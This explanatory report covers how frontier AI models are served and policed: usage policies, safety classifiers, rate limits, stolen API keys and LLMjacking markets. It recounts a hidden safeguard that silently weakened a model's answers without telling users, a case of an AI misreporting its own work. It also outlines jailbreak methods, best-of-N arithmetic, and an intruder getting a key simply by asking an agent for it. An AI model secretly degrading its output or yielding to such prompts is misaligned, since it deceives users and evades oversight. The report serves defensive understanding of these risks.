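# Operational readiness for frontier AI model releases: usage limits, abuse detection and auditability

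## How a frontier model is served and where it can be controlled

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. In late 2026, examples include OpenAI's GPT-6 models and Anthropic's Claude Fable models. Such a model takes in text, and often images and files, and produces prose, computer code or commands for other software. It runs on specialised chips in data centres. Almost none of its users have a copy, so they send requests over the internet to the company that runs it (the provider) and receive answers.

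Operational readiness concerns the arrangements around that exchange. Before a provider opens a new model to the public, it has to decide what people may do with it, how much they may use it, how closely to check who they are, how to detect misuse, what to record, and what to do when a safeguard fails. These decisions are difficult mainly because harmful requests often look the same as harmless ones. Many of the model's abilities are dual use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful ends. An engineer who wants to repair a software flaw and an intruder who wants to exploit it both need to find it first, and they may ask for help in the same words.

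Providers apply the strictest safeguards to cyberattacks and biological weapons, where a model might write malware, work out how to break into a network or supply dangerous laboratory know-how. They also look for fraud, spam, influence operations (one operator running many accounts to push a political message) and surveillance of people by a government or an employer. Illicit distillation, which harms the provider first, is training a rival model on the outputs of the provider's model, against its terms, to obtain part of its ability without its safeguards. Stolen access, where an intruder uses a paying customer's credentials, can serve any of these ends. In September 2026, Anthropic reported in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* "substantial evidence of attempted misuse" of AI models over the previous few months, from fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks, some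 of it through business customers' credentials. The company published no counts with that statement.

### Why control depends on hosting

A provider can act against such uses only while the model stays on computers that the provider or a partner controls. Shevlane (2022) set out the theory of this arrangement in *Structured Access*. He describes an AI model as both a file that people can copy, study and alter, and a tool that they can use. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the file.

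Structured access needs two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the model, for what purpose and how much. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from retraining the model to remove its safeguards or building a copy without them. Use controls are largely ineffective without this second set, because users could remove the restrictions.

OpenAI's early releases show this change. In 2019, it at first published only the smaller versions of GPT-2 because it believed they would write less convincing fake news. These versions were also worse at everything else, and OpenAI could not police what people did with downloaded copies. In 2020, it kept GPT-3 on its own servers and let approved users reach it through a web page and an API, the interface through which other software sends requests to a model. OpenAI could now sort uses into those that were generally safe (pulling keywords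 out of a passage), those that were forbidden (spam) and those it would consider case by case (writing social media posts). It could monitor what customers did, cut off those who broke the rules, and change the rules later. It also discouraged outside developers from building open-ended chatbots on GPT-3. OpenAI launched a chatbot of this kind itself, ChatGPT, in 2022.

A partial release does not solve the problem. Shevlane gives the example of DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot whose developers worried about offensive replies and so published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could not run the model without that code, but those who found a substitute online had the whole system. A developer also cannot recall a published file, and anyone who has it can share it. For the same reasons, most of the controls that OpenAI and Anthropic now rely on have no equivalent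 for open-weight models, whose files anyone may download.

One objection to structured access is that it concentrates power in a few companies with commercial interests. Shevlane answers that governments or independent bodies can set the terms of access, just as the law forbids shops to sell alcohol to children. He adds that free distribution lets each user do as they please but gives them no say in what others do. He also doubts that wide availability favours the weak, since handcuffs are easy to get but it is still the police who make arrests with them. These are good reasons not to assume that open release spreads power evenly, but they do not show that a company will use its control well. The outside governance his answer depends on was also mostly a proposal when he wrote.

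### What the provider can see on each route

How much control hosting gives depends on whose computers run the model and which intermediaries are between the model and the user.

A provider sees most in its own apps, such as ChatGPT or the Claude website and phone app. Each person has an account, and the app can display a warning or switch to another model mid-conversation. Over the API, the provider normally still receives every prompt and answer, but the account belongs to a business customer, which may be sending requests for a handful of employees or for millions of members of the public.

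When a business builds its own product on a model, the provider can read a request without knowing who typed it. OpenAI recommends that customers attach a "safety identifier" to each request. This is a string computed from a username or email address, and it stays the same for each person without revealing their name. The identifier is optional, but without it OpenAI may be unable to penalise only the offending user, and repeated violations can lead OpenAI to restrict the whole organisation's access.

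Cloud companies also resell access, and the product names don't reliably show who can see customers' data. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), offers Claude in two forms. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS runs the model, sets the rate limits and processes the data. On Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic does all three and AWS handles sign-in and billing, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*. For Bedrock, AWS copies the model's software into accounts that AWS staff operate. AWS's *Data protection* states that model providers cannot access those accounts, and therefore cannot see customers' prompts, answers or logs.

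AWS therefore polices Bedrock itself. Under the terms in *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS runs automated analysis on stored traffic for most OpenAI models and for Claude Fable, may ask a customer to explain its use, and may suspend a customer that breaks the rules or does not reply. If an operation split its work between Bedrock and Anthropic's own API, each company would hold only part of the evidence.

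Microsoft's equivalent service, Foundry, works differently. Anthropic still operates Claude and processes the data when customers choose to have the model "hosted on Azure", Microsoft's cloud, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*. InfoQ (2026), a software news site, reported that automatic safeguards can send flagged content from this Azure-hosted version to Anthropic's reviewers.

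These boundaries can also change quickly. Prompts to every earlier Claude model had stayed inside AWS, but when Claude Fable 5 reached Bedrock in June 2026, customers had to let AWS pass their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). By November AWS had ended this sharing. Under AWS's *Data retention* policy, prompts to the Fable models stay within AWS, and AWS staff carry out any human review.

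### Trained behaviour and detection

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, surveyed its members' safeguards in *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) and sorted them into five families: limiting what a model knows, training how it behaves, detecting misuse and intervening, controlling who has access, and helping outside defenders. The distinction between trained behaviour and detection matters for understanding the daily running of a model because the two fail in different ways.

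Developers train the model itself to decline harmful requests by showing it examples of good refusals or rewarding answers that people or other AI systems prefer. Users can sometimes bypass this training with a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A model that refuses a blunt question may answer it once the user rewords it, breaks it into steps or sets it in a different context. Customers who can retrain a model on their own data can also undo its safety training, sometimes with only a few dozen harmful examples. If developers overcorrect, the model refuses ordinary medical questions.

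Detection happens outside the main model, mainly through safety classifiers, which are smaller automated systems that judge whether a request or answer falls in a forbidden category. Some classifiers are language models that read the text. Others, known as probes, look for patterns in the main model's internal calculations and cost far less to run. When a classifier flags something, the provider can block the answer, close the session, send the case to a human reviewer or, in severe cases, report it to the police. The provider can make a classifier stricter without retraining the main model, but this also blocks more innocent requests. Classifiers add cost and delay, and those that read text are prone to miss a harmful task that the user has split into harmless-looking steps or spread over several accounts. The Forum was describing its own members' practices and offered little measurement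 of how well they work.

Providers combine model training with monitoring. OpenAI, for example, trained its Astra model to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably and added monitoring that can stop activity that looks unauthorised.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant, which a software firm has built on a provider's API, how to get past a web server's login page. She may well be testing her employer's site.

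The firm's software sends her request with an API key, a secret string that identifies the firm's account. The provider checks the key and rejects requests that lack a valid one or come from accounts it has closed. Someone using a stolen but valid key passes this check, and Anthropic says that such thefts are difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour.

The next control is the rate limit, which caps the number of requests or tokens in a given period. Providers measure use in tokens, units of text that are each roughly a short word or part of one. The cap slows anyone who needs volume, such as a spammer or someone collecting outputs for distillation, but it doesn't stop a single dangerous question because it applies regardless of content.

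A classifier then checks the input. In the Fable models, it checks everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so text the programmer did not type can trigger it, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* warns. An input check is good at recognising an open request for an attack tool, but it cannot determine whether the server belongs to the programmer's employer. It may therefore block her request and let through an attacker who asks less directly.

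A flag at this stage need not lead to a refusal. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes adding instructions to the model's prompt to steer the answer away from harm. OpenAI may hold a response for a further automated check and then let it continue. Its *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* tells users that a notice of such a check does not in itself mean they broke the rules. Anthropic also makes heavy use of fallback, sending flagged requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them. Fallback is automatic in Anthropic's apps, but API customers such as the programmer's firm have to switch it on. Their responses then name the model that answered, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*.

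If the request reaches the main model, its training shapes the response. The model can consider the whole conversation, including the programmer's statement that she has permission. But it cannot independently confirm that statement, and a good jailbreak exploits this.

Classifiers also check the answer, in some systems while the model is still generating it. This catches harmful answers to innocent-looking questions. Anthropic's classifiers can stop an answer partway, and the company tells customers to discard the incomplete text, but they may already have received some of it. An answer that is harmless by itself but useful as part of an attack will usually get through.

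The provider then logs the exchange, unless it has agreed with the firm to keep nothing. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs, which can contain prompts, responses and classifier results, for up to 30 days by default. Later investigation of misuse depends on such logs, though they do not prevent misuse by themselves.

That investigation is offline monitoring, the analysis of stored traffic after the answers have gone out. It can find patterns that no check on a single request would show. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the examples of espionage, data-extortion campaigns and "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one works. To find such patterns in computer use and possible cyber misuse, Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for each account. Offline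 monitoring cannot withhold answers already given, and it needs stored data. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) conceded that the company's existing checks for customers whose data it does not keep looked at each interaction alone, while some serious risks may show only across several.

The last control is action against the account. *Safety checks*, OpenAI's guide, describes the process for GPT-5 and later models. An organisation whose requests repeatedly reach high risk thresholds gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, OpenAI ends the organisation's access to the model. A determined offender can still open another account or steal a key. If the programmer's firm attached a safety identifier to her requests, OpenAI may suspend only her, after warnings and a human review. Otherwise, everyone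 who uses the assistant could lose access.

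## The written rules on what users may do

The programmer could have checked whether she was allowed to ask about the login page before sending her question. The rules are spread across several documents that do not all apply to the same people.

The main rules for users are in the usage policy. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who sends input to its models, including people who have no account with Anthropic, such as the end users of another firm's product. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. The terms of service are the contract with the account holder. Anthropic has one set for individuals on its Free, Pro and Max plans, and another for businesses that use the API or a company plan. A supported-region list names the countries where a provider offers its service. Under Anthropic's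 usage policy, customers must also follow this list in their own dealings, so a firm that gives its users access to Claude in an unlisted country breaks the policy.

A system card is the technical report that a developer publishes with a new model, covering the model's tests and safeguards. It places no duties on users, but it is sometimes the only place where the developer describes a limit.

OpenAI's Model Spec is the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave, and OpenAI trains the models to follow it. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work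 within both. Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found this chain of command and the red lines fundamentally unchanged. Only OpenAI can set the top-level rules, but users can override some of the lower ones by asking, so a refusal may reflect a fixed limit or only a default. Anthropic's counterpart is Claude's constitution, which Mowshowitz describes as more concerned with character and virtue than with rules of action.

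These documents set different limits. Anthropic states in its usage policy that running into a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". A user can therefore follow every rule and still not get an answer.

### Three jobs under three policies

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid child sexual abuse material, fraud, spam and attacks on other people's computers. Their policies differ more on specific uses.

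Anthropic's policy would forbid a security researcher from looking for flaws in a hospital's booking website without the hospital's permission, because it covers discovering flaws as well as exploiting them. It explicitly allows work on systems the user owns or operates, work with the owner's permission, and work within an authorised bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders to report flaws. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid destroying, compromising or breaching other people's systems, and give "malicious or abusive cyber activity" as an example. If the researcher only looked for flaws and then told the hospital, she could argue that she had compromised nothing. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids content that facilitates malware, or abuse of and interference with other people's infrastructure, and does not mention the owner's permission.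 Google may make exceptions for educational or scientific reasons, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm, but the researcher could not know beforehand whether she would qualify.

A letting agency that wants a model to rank rental applications faces different rules from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic requires meaningful review by a qualified person who can change the ranking before the agency acts on it, and the agency must tell applicants that it used AI. Anthropic waives the review for some decisions wholly in a person's favour, such as paying an insurance claim, but not for approving a tenant. OpenAI requires human review of any automated step that materially affects someone's housing, but its usage policy doesn't require the agency to tell applicants that it used AI. Google requires human supervision only where an automated decision has a "material detrimental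 impact on individual rights", so an agency might reasonably conclude that it could automate acceptances and check only the rejections.

In the third job, a small firm has used a frontier model to label its customers' emails and now wants to train its own cheap model on those labels. Anthropic's usage policy bars using outputs to train an AI model without its authorisation, with no exception for small or harmless models. OpenAI's ban is narrower in that it covers only models intended as alternatives to or substitutes for OpenAI's models or services, but wider in that it extends to writing training tasks, scoring answers and filtering data, even when somebody else trains the resulting model. The email firm is probably not the target, but its model might count as a substitute if it replaces calls the firm used to pay OpenAI for. According to ConductAtlas, Google covers this subject in its general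 terms of service rather than in its prohibited-use policy.

A customer's permissions can also depend on decisions made outside the public policy. Anthropic may agree to different restrictions with government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate. OpenAI grants case-by-case exceptions to named partners. It also requires prior approval for national security, intelligence and law enforcement uses, and for services that pass on direct access to its models. If such a customer does something the policy forbids, an outsider cannot tell from the policy alone whether the customer broke a rule or negotiated an exception.

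### Anthropic's four categories of cyber request

Usage policies don't specify what the automated safeguards will block. Anthropic described this in unusual detail for cyber requests in July 2026, when it returned Claude Fable 5 to general use after a suspension. It sorted the requests into four categories, which refer to exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) and penetration tests (staged attacks on a system, with its owner's agreement, to find its weak points).

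| Category | Examples | What Anthropic wants the classifiers to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing or debugging malware; evading antivirus software; copying stolen data out of a network; sabotaging power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; writing exploits; getting round a login; security tests of industrial controls or payment networks; finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find | Block, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to known good actors |
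| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; researching people or networks from open sources; finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Secure coding; fixing known flaws; installing patches; analysing logs; taking malware apart to study it; teaching | Allow; any block is probably a false alarm |

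Anthropic draws the first line at activities that help attackers far more than defenders. It prohibits these activities, some of which are overtly criminal or contribute to very serious harm. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use a few of them, including evading detection and copying data out of a network, but it blocks those too because they could do so much harm and are so common in real attacks.

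Security professionals do high-risk dual-use work every day. Anthropic's position is that this work differs from crime in who is doing it and under what authorisation. As with the programmer's login question, a classifier cannot check either from the request alone. Blocking the whole category ignores these differences and most affects people whose work Anthropic's own usage policy permits, though they can apply for adjusted access through the company's Cyber Verification Program.

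Low-risk use tends to be defensive, and Anthropic does not consider it highly concerning. The company still blocks many low-risk requests so that fewer high-risk ones get through. These probably harmless requests that it deliberately blocks form its safety margin, which is wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Benign use has little or no potential for abuse, so Anthropic has no reason to want it blocked.

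Finding flaws appears in two rows because attackers' and defenders' interests are hardest to separate there. Anthropic shares the security profession's long-held view that defenders gain more from a published flaw than attackers do, and it notes that the US government generally favours disclosure too. But attackers can build exploits from public reports or by studying a patch, so Anthropic blocks the automatic writing of exploits. It also tries to keep Fable 5 from finding very complex flaws that usually only top experts can identify. If many available models could find a flaw, though, Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find and fix it too, because stopping Fable 5 from doing so would hinder attackers little.

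This is a sensible way to think about added risk, but it is hard to apply as a rule. Someone who asks a model to search a program for flaws does not yet know which flaws it contains, let alone whether a competing model would have found them. The classifier also lacks this information when the request arrives.

The programmer's request to get past her employer's login page is high-risk dual use, because the table lists bypassing authentication there. Even if her employer's permission makes the request acceptable under the usage policy, Fable 5 should not help her. A colleague who asks for a program that antivirus software will not detect is requesting a prohibited use, even with a signed contract to test the firm's defences. If a third engineer pastes in some of the firm's source code and asks whether it contains security flaws, her request belongs in the low-risk row if the flaws are ordinary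 and the high-risk row if they are obscure, but nobody can know which until someone has found them. If a scanner had already identified the flaw and she had asked only for a repair, her request would be in the benign row.

The table does not cover all misuse. For example, the cyber classifiers do not cover a fraudulent email that contains no malware, though the usage policy forbids it and Anthropic has separate classifiers for some kinds of misuse outside the table.

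### The limit that users could not see

At Fable 5's launch on 9 June 2026, Anthropic named three subjects that its new classifiers covered: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. Flagged requests would go to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and "users will be informed whenever this occurs". Anthropic described a fourth subject, frontier model development, only in the 319-page system card. Its examples were building pipelines for a model's initial training, infrastructure for training across many machines, and AI chip design.

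Here Anthropic chose to have Fable 5 answer less well without the user knowing, rather than refuse or switch models. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) reproduces the original wording, which lists three possible methods: altering the prompt, steering the model's internal calculations, and retraining a small part of the model. Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

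Anthropic's stated reason was that a model able to speed up AI research could help other developers build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. The company said it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms already forbade using Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that a technical limit would also apply to the people most willing to ignore those terms.

That explains why Anthropic might restrict the work, but not why it would hide the restriction. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* suggests that hiding it could hinder automated jailbreaks. Some of these send many versions of a prompt and use each visible block to decide what to try next, and a slightly worse answer gives them much less information. The essay also notes a weakness in this explanation. If silence protects so well, Anthropic should have had more reason to use it against cyberattacks,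 where it chose to notify users.

Researchers objected within hours. Goldman (2026) collected several complaints in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while weakening it for everyone else. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, made a narrower objection in *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. He found the visible cyber and biology filters frustrating but consistent, and asked why Anthropic had not simply built a visible filter for AI research too.

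The strongest objection in *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* is practical. Users had helped make earlier Claude safeguards more precise by complaining about mistaken blocks, but they cannot complain about a block they never see. Anthropic could also widen a hidden limit without outsiders clearly noticing. Safety researchers, whose work often resembles frontier development, could not tell whether the limit covered them, and some hesitated to use the model at all. The critics gave no examples of spoiled answers, but such answers would have been very hard to recognise because the limit was hidden.

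Anthropic reversed the policy almost at once. "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right," a spokesperson told Goldman on 10 June. The next day Anthropic revised the system card and recorded the change in the card's changelog. According to the revised *System Card* (2026), flagged requests now get the same visible fallback as requests in the other three subjects, and API customers who have not enabled fallback receive a refusal labelled with its category.

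Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* noted that the restriction itself stayed, and Anthropic warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thinks the company was entitled to withhold its model from rivals, even for partly competitive reasons, and that its serious mistake was doing so secretly. That seems right, because customers who don't know an answer has been weakened may build on it instead of taking the work elsewhere.

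### Rules that people can follow and check

Users can comply with a rule only if it depends on something they can find out before they act. Anthropic's clause on authorisation meets that standard because users can ask the server's owner. So does its requirement to tell people when a high-stakes recommendation came from AI. OpenAI's phrase "malicious or abusive cyber activity" is less clear, and users would need a worked example or someone at the company to ask. Users also need to know whether a block means they broke a rule, and where to apply if their work is legitimate. Anthropic's usage policy covers both points.

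An auditor needs a predicted result and a way to observe the actual one. To test Anthropic's table, an auditor could write a hundred requests for each row, send them to Fable 5 and count how many are blocked. Helping with ransomware or refusing to explain how to install a patch would be a clear failure. The low-risk row is harder to judge because Anthropic expects to allow "many" of these requests and block "a large fraction", which would fit a block rate of either 20% or 70%. Publishing a target range for the block rate would make that row testable.

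The rule on finding flaws would need a list of comparison models and a date, because the threshold changes whenever another company releases a better model. Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a famous flaw from 2021, as an example in a draft scale for grading jailbreaks. A model that found it in December of that year, when no other tool could, would have helped attackers a great deal, but finding it today would give them nothing because every scanner detects it. The table can also go out of date, since Anthropic reserves the right to change the classifiers and has since released Fable 5.1. An auditor therefore has to know which version of the rules she is testing.

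The hidden limit on AI development failed the auditor's test completely, because she could have detected it only by comparing Fable 5's answers with those of an unrestricted copy and ruling out ordinary variation in quality. With a notice or a refusal category, she can count the cases in which the safeguard acts. She still cannot judge every case, because Anthropic defines frontier model development mainly by a few examples. A reader commenting on *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* reported that Fable 5 had switched him to Opus 4.8 while he was checking and trying to correct the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The answers were good enough that he would have missed the switch without the notice, and even with it he could not tell whether the safeguard had acted correctly.

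Examples help most when they cover borderline cases. Mowshowitz complains that many new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. Anthropic's table also leaves a difficult case unresolved. It lists debugging malware as prohibited and reverse engineering malware as benign, but an analyst who has captured a broken sample may need to debug it before she can study it.

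## Rate limits, spending caps and stolen keys

Rate limits and spending caps restrict how much people may ask of a model, while a usage policy restricts what they may ask it to do. Providers measure usage in several units because a request can contain a single line or a whole book. OpenAI's *Rate limits* lists caps on requests and tokens, per minute and per day, and reaching any one of them stops further requests. For example, a customer limited to 20 requests and 150,000 tokens a minute can reach the request limit with 20 short questions. Subscriptions for individuals often have allowances that cover several hours or a week. Business accounts also have a monthly spending cap in dollars.

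These limits usually apply to an organisation or project rather than to a single API key. Under Anthropic's *Rate limits*, they apply to the whole organisation, which can set lower limits for separate workspaces. OpenAI applies them to the organisation and to each project inside it, and under Google's *Rate limits* they apply to each project. The software firm that built the coding assistant would therefore gain no capacity by creating ten more keys, but a thief who copies one unrestricted key can use up an allowance that several of the firm's products share.

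### The token bucket

Anthropic enforces its rate limits with the token bucket, a standard algorithm. The "tokens" in the name are permits to send something and have nothing to do with units of text. Each customer has a bucket that holds at most B permits and refills at r permits a second. When a request arrives, the system works out the current balance:

allowance = min(B, old allowance + r × elapsed time)

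If the balance covers the request, the system deducts the amount needed and lets the request through. If not, it returns an error, usually with the number of seconds to wait.

Suppose B is 60 requests, r is one request a second, and the bucket starts full. A burst of 50 requests passes and leaves 10. Twenty seconds later the balance is min(60, 10 + 20) = 30, so if 40 more requests arrive together, 30 pass and 10 fail. The customer then sends nothing for 90 seconds. The refill would come to 90, but the bucket holds only 60, so the customer can't save up more than 60 requests, however long they wait.

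The bucket size B matters as well as the refill rate r, because a customer can send up to B + rt requests in any t seconds. Here that allows 120 requests in the first minute, twice the nominal rate. If B were 1, the maximum would be 61, but two simultaneous requests would cause an error. Anthropic publishes its rates per minute but not its bucket sizes, and it warns that it may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request a second.

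Providers also limit how fast use can grow. Anthropic lets a customer's use of a model rise only a fixed amount above its highest recent per-minute level, so a sudden surge can fail even when it is well inside the rate limit. As a rule of thumb, OpenAI advises customers who have reached a million input tokens a minute to grow by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, going from one million to ten million takes about an hour and a half.

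### What each tier allows

The limits depend on the customer's usage tier, which rises with payments and history. The table gives OpenAI's figures for its Astra models in late November 2026, Anthropic's for Claude Fable 5.2 at the start of December, and Google's for its Gemini API in late September.

| Tier | How a customer qualifies | Monthly ceiling | Short-term limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Free | Be in a supported country | $100 | Shown in the customer's account |
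| OpenAI Build | Buy $5 of credit in total | $500 | 5,000 requests and 1 million tokens a minute |
| OpenAI Launch | Buy $100 in total | $5,000 | 10,000 requests and 4 million tokens a minute |
| OpenAI Grow | Buy $500 in total | $200,000 | 15,000 requests and 40 million tokens a minute |
| Anthropic Evaluation | New or little-used account | Below Start | Below Start |
| Anthropic Start | Usage history and account standing | $500 | 4,000 requests, 500,000 input and 100,000 output tokens a minute |
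| Anthropic Build | As above | $1,000 | 10,000 requests, 1.5 million input and 300,000 output tokens a minute |
| Anthropic Scale | As above | $200,000 | 13,000 requests, 4 million input and 800,000 output tokens a minute |
| Google Tier 1 | Link an active billing account | $250 | $10 of use in 10 minutes |
| Google Tier 2 | Pay $100, then wait until 3 days after the first payment | $2,000 | $50 in 10 minutes |
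| Google Tier 3 | Pay $1,000, then wait until 30 days after the first payment | $20,000 to over $100,000 | $200 in 10 minutes |

OpenAI raises customers' limits automatically as their purchases cross each threshold, so a customer who buys $500 of credit can qualify to spend up to $200,000 a month. Google also raises limits automatically and counts spending on any of its cloud services, though it occasionally refuses an upgrade. Anthropic does not publish its thresholds. Customers can request higher limits once they use at least half of their current ones, according to Anthropic's *Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API*.

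None of these conditions shows what a customer intends. Google's waiting periods probably deter fraud better than OpenAI's purchase thresholds, because someone opening throwaway accounts can buy $500 of credit in minutes but can't shorten a month-long wait.

### Capacity, bills and abuse

OpenAI says it uses rate limits to keep access fair, manage the load on its servers and protect against abuse. Its example of abuse is a flood of requests meant to overload the service, a much narrower problem than someone using the model to plan a break-in.

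Much of the detailed design of rate limits is about sharing scarce chips. Anthropic does not count input read from its cache, a temporary store of input it has already processed, toward these limits. A customer with a limit of 2 million input tokens a minute who draws 80% of its input from the cache can therefore send 10 million. This makes sense for rationing computing but does nothing to slow misuse. Anthropic's batch service, for work that can wait, accepts up to 100,000 requests in one batch and has no growth limit. The Evaluation tier is more clearly designed to prevent abuse, since Anthropic describes its low starting limits as part of how it prevents fraud.

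Spending caps protect customers from large bills and vary in strictness. OpenAI offers an alert, which sends a message while traffic continues, and a hard limit, which blocks further requests. Customers who reach Anthropic's monthly ceiling lose access until the first of the next month unless Anthropic raises the limit sooner. Google caps each billing account, and customers can separately cap their own projects, according to Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*. The project caps take about ten minutes to act, and customers pay for anything they spend in that time, according to PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs*.

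Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000 bill despite $7 budget* reports that an attacker used a customer's forgotten public key to send 60,000 requests and exceed his $1,400 spending cap. Another user reported a $44,000 bill that grew to $128,000 after they had paused the API. The security firm Truffle Security traces part of the problem to Google's key format. Developers had long used Google Cloud keys only to identify a project, sometimes in public code. When someone enables the Gemini API in such a project, those old keys also work for Gemini.

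### Repeated attempts at a jailbreak

Volume matters for misuse when an attacker can simply keep trying. If each attempt at a jailbreak succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

A safeguard that fails once in a thousand attempts has about a 10% chance of failing at least once over 100 attempts, 63% over 1,000 and 99% over 5,000. Making the safeguard ten times more reliable lowers the chance over 1,000 attempts to about 10%, as does limiting the attempts to 100.

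Business rate limits are far too high to prevent this. If each attempt takes 500 input tokens and draws a 100-token refusal, a customer on Anthropic's Start tier could make 1,000 attempts on Fable 5.2 in one minute, once past the growth limit. At one attempt a minute, the same attack would take almost 17 hours. To keep the attacker's chance of success below 1% when p is 0.1%, the provider would have to stop the attacker after ten attempts. A volume cap that low would also stop ordinary customers, so the provider has to detect the refused requests.

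The formula assumes that attempts are independent and all have the same chance of success. In practice, near-identical prompts tend to fail together, which helps the defender. An attacker who learns from each refusal raises p, which helps the attacker. Harmful requests also differ in difficulty. Suppose that half of them have a 0.2% chance per attempt and the other half never work. The average is still 0.1%, but after 1,000 attempts at each request, the attacker has succeeded with only about 43% of the requests.

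"Best-of-N Jailbreaking" (2024) is consistent with this. It tested automated small random changes to a prompt, such as scrambled spelling and odd capital letters, and found that the success rate kept rising over thousands of attempts on the leading models of that time. The rate rose more slowly than the formula predicts for a single value of p, but regularly enough for the paper to forecast large runs from small ones. Later work explained the slower rise by differences between requests, some of which succeed within a few attempts while others have a tiny chance each time. These results do not give a value of p for the models and classifiers of late 2026.

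### The theft of METR's key

So far we have assumed that the attacker pays for a single account. An attacker with several accounts multiplies N, and some operators have used thousands of accounts for distillation. Stolen accounts are even more useful to an attacker, because they already have a payment history and a high tier, and the owner is billed for the usage.

METR, which evaluates frontier models, often before their release, had a key stolen in this way (METR, 2026). In March 2026 one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, deliberately placed on the public internet behind a Google sign-in page. An AI system had written much of the server's app, and a flaw in that code silently switched the sign-in off. METR suspects that the attacker found the server by searching lists of newly registered websites for words related to AI agents. The attacker then asked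 an agent on the server for its API key and got it.

Over three weeks the attacker used credits worth about $600,000, an average of nearly $29,000 a day. METR lost no money because the model's developer had provided the credits free, but nobody noticed the attack partly because there was no bill. At the time, METR also had no way to set a spending limit on such a key. Its staff were used to very heavy traffic and to spurious rate-limit errors from unreleased models, and its internal dashboard did not show everyone which requests had hit a limit.

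An ordinary monthly spending cap would have helped, but slowly. At the average pace of the theft, the thief would have taken a week to reach the $200,000 a month that OpenAI and Anthropic allow in their highest standard tiers. Google's Tier 3 limit of $200 in ten minutes works out at $28,800 a day, so a steady theft on this scale would have stayed just under it.

METR limited the harm by separating its keys. It keeps credentials for unreleased models, and for models without their normal safeguards, behind stricter barriers than credentials for public models. The researcher had no access to the more protected credentials, and METR found no sign that the thief gained access to anything beyond the single key. METR was attacked again in May. The attackers appeared to want money and perhaps access to frontier models. They used AI agents to probe METR's public systems and tried to phish its staff,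 but METR believes they obtained no private data.

### The trade in stolen access

LLMjacking is the use of someone else's access to a large language model (LLM), and some thieves now supply an organised market for it. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on break-ins that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, handled during the year. The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) reports that charges passed $100,000 in a single day in some incidents and reached $1 million at some organisations before they cut off the access.

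The thieves most often got in with stolen or exposed cloud credentials, which can give access to much more than a model. One group used a fake sign-up page to persuade people to visit the real AI service, copy their session data and paste it into a form. The data contained an active access token, so the group didn't need a password or a second login step.

Google also found that some criminals now specialise in breaking in and others in selling the access (Muncaster, 2026, *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*). The sellers run gateways that Google calls "LLM Mixers", which pool stolen keys and pass customers' requests through them. One such service offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month, while a victim company bore almost $1 million in costs (Sugue, 2026, *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*). In several incidents, the attackers switched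 on AI services that the victim had never enabled.

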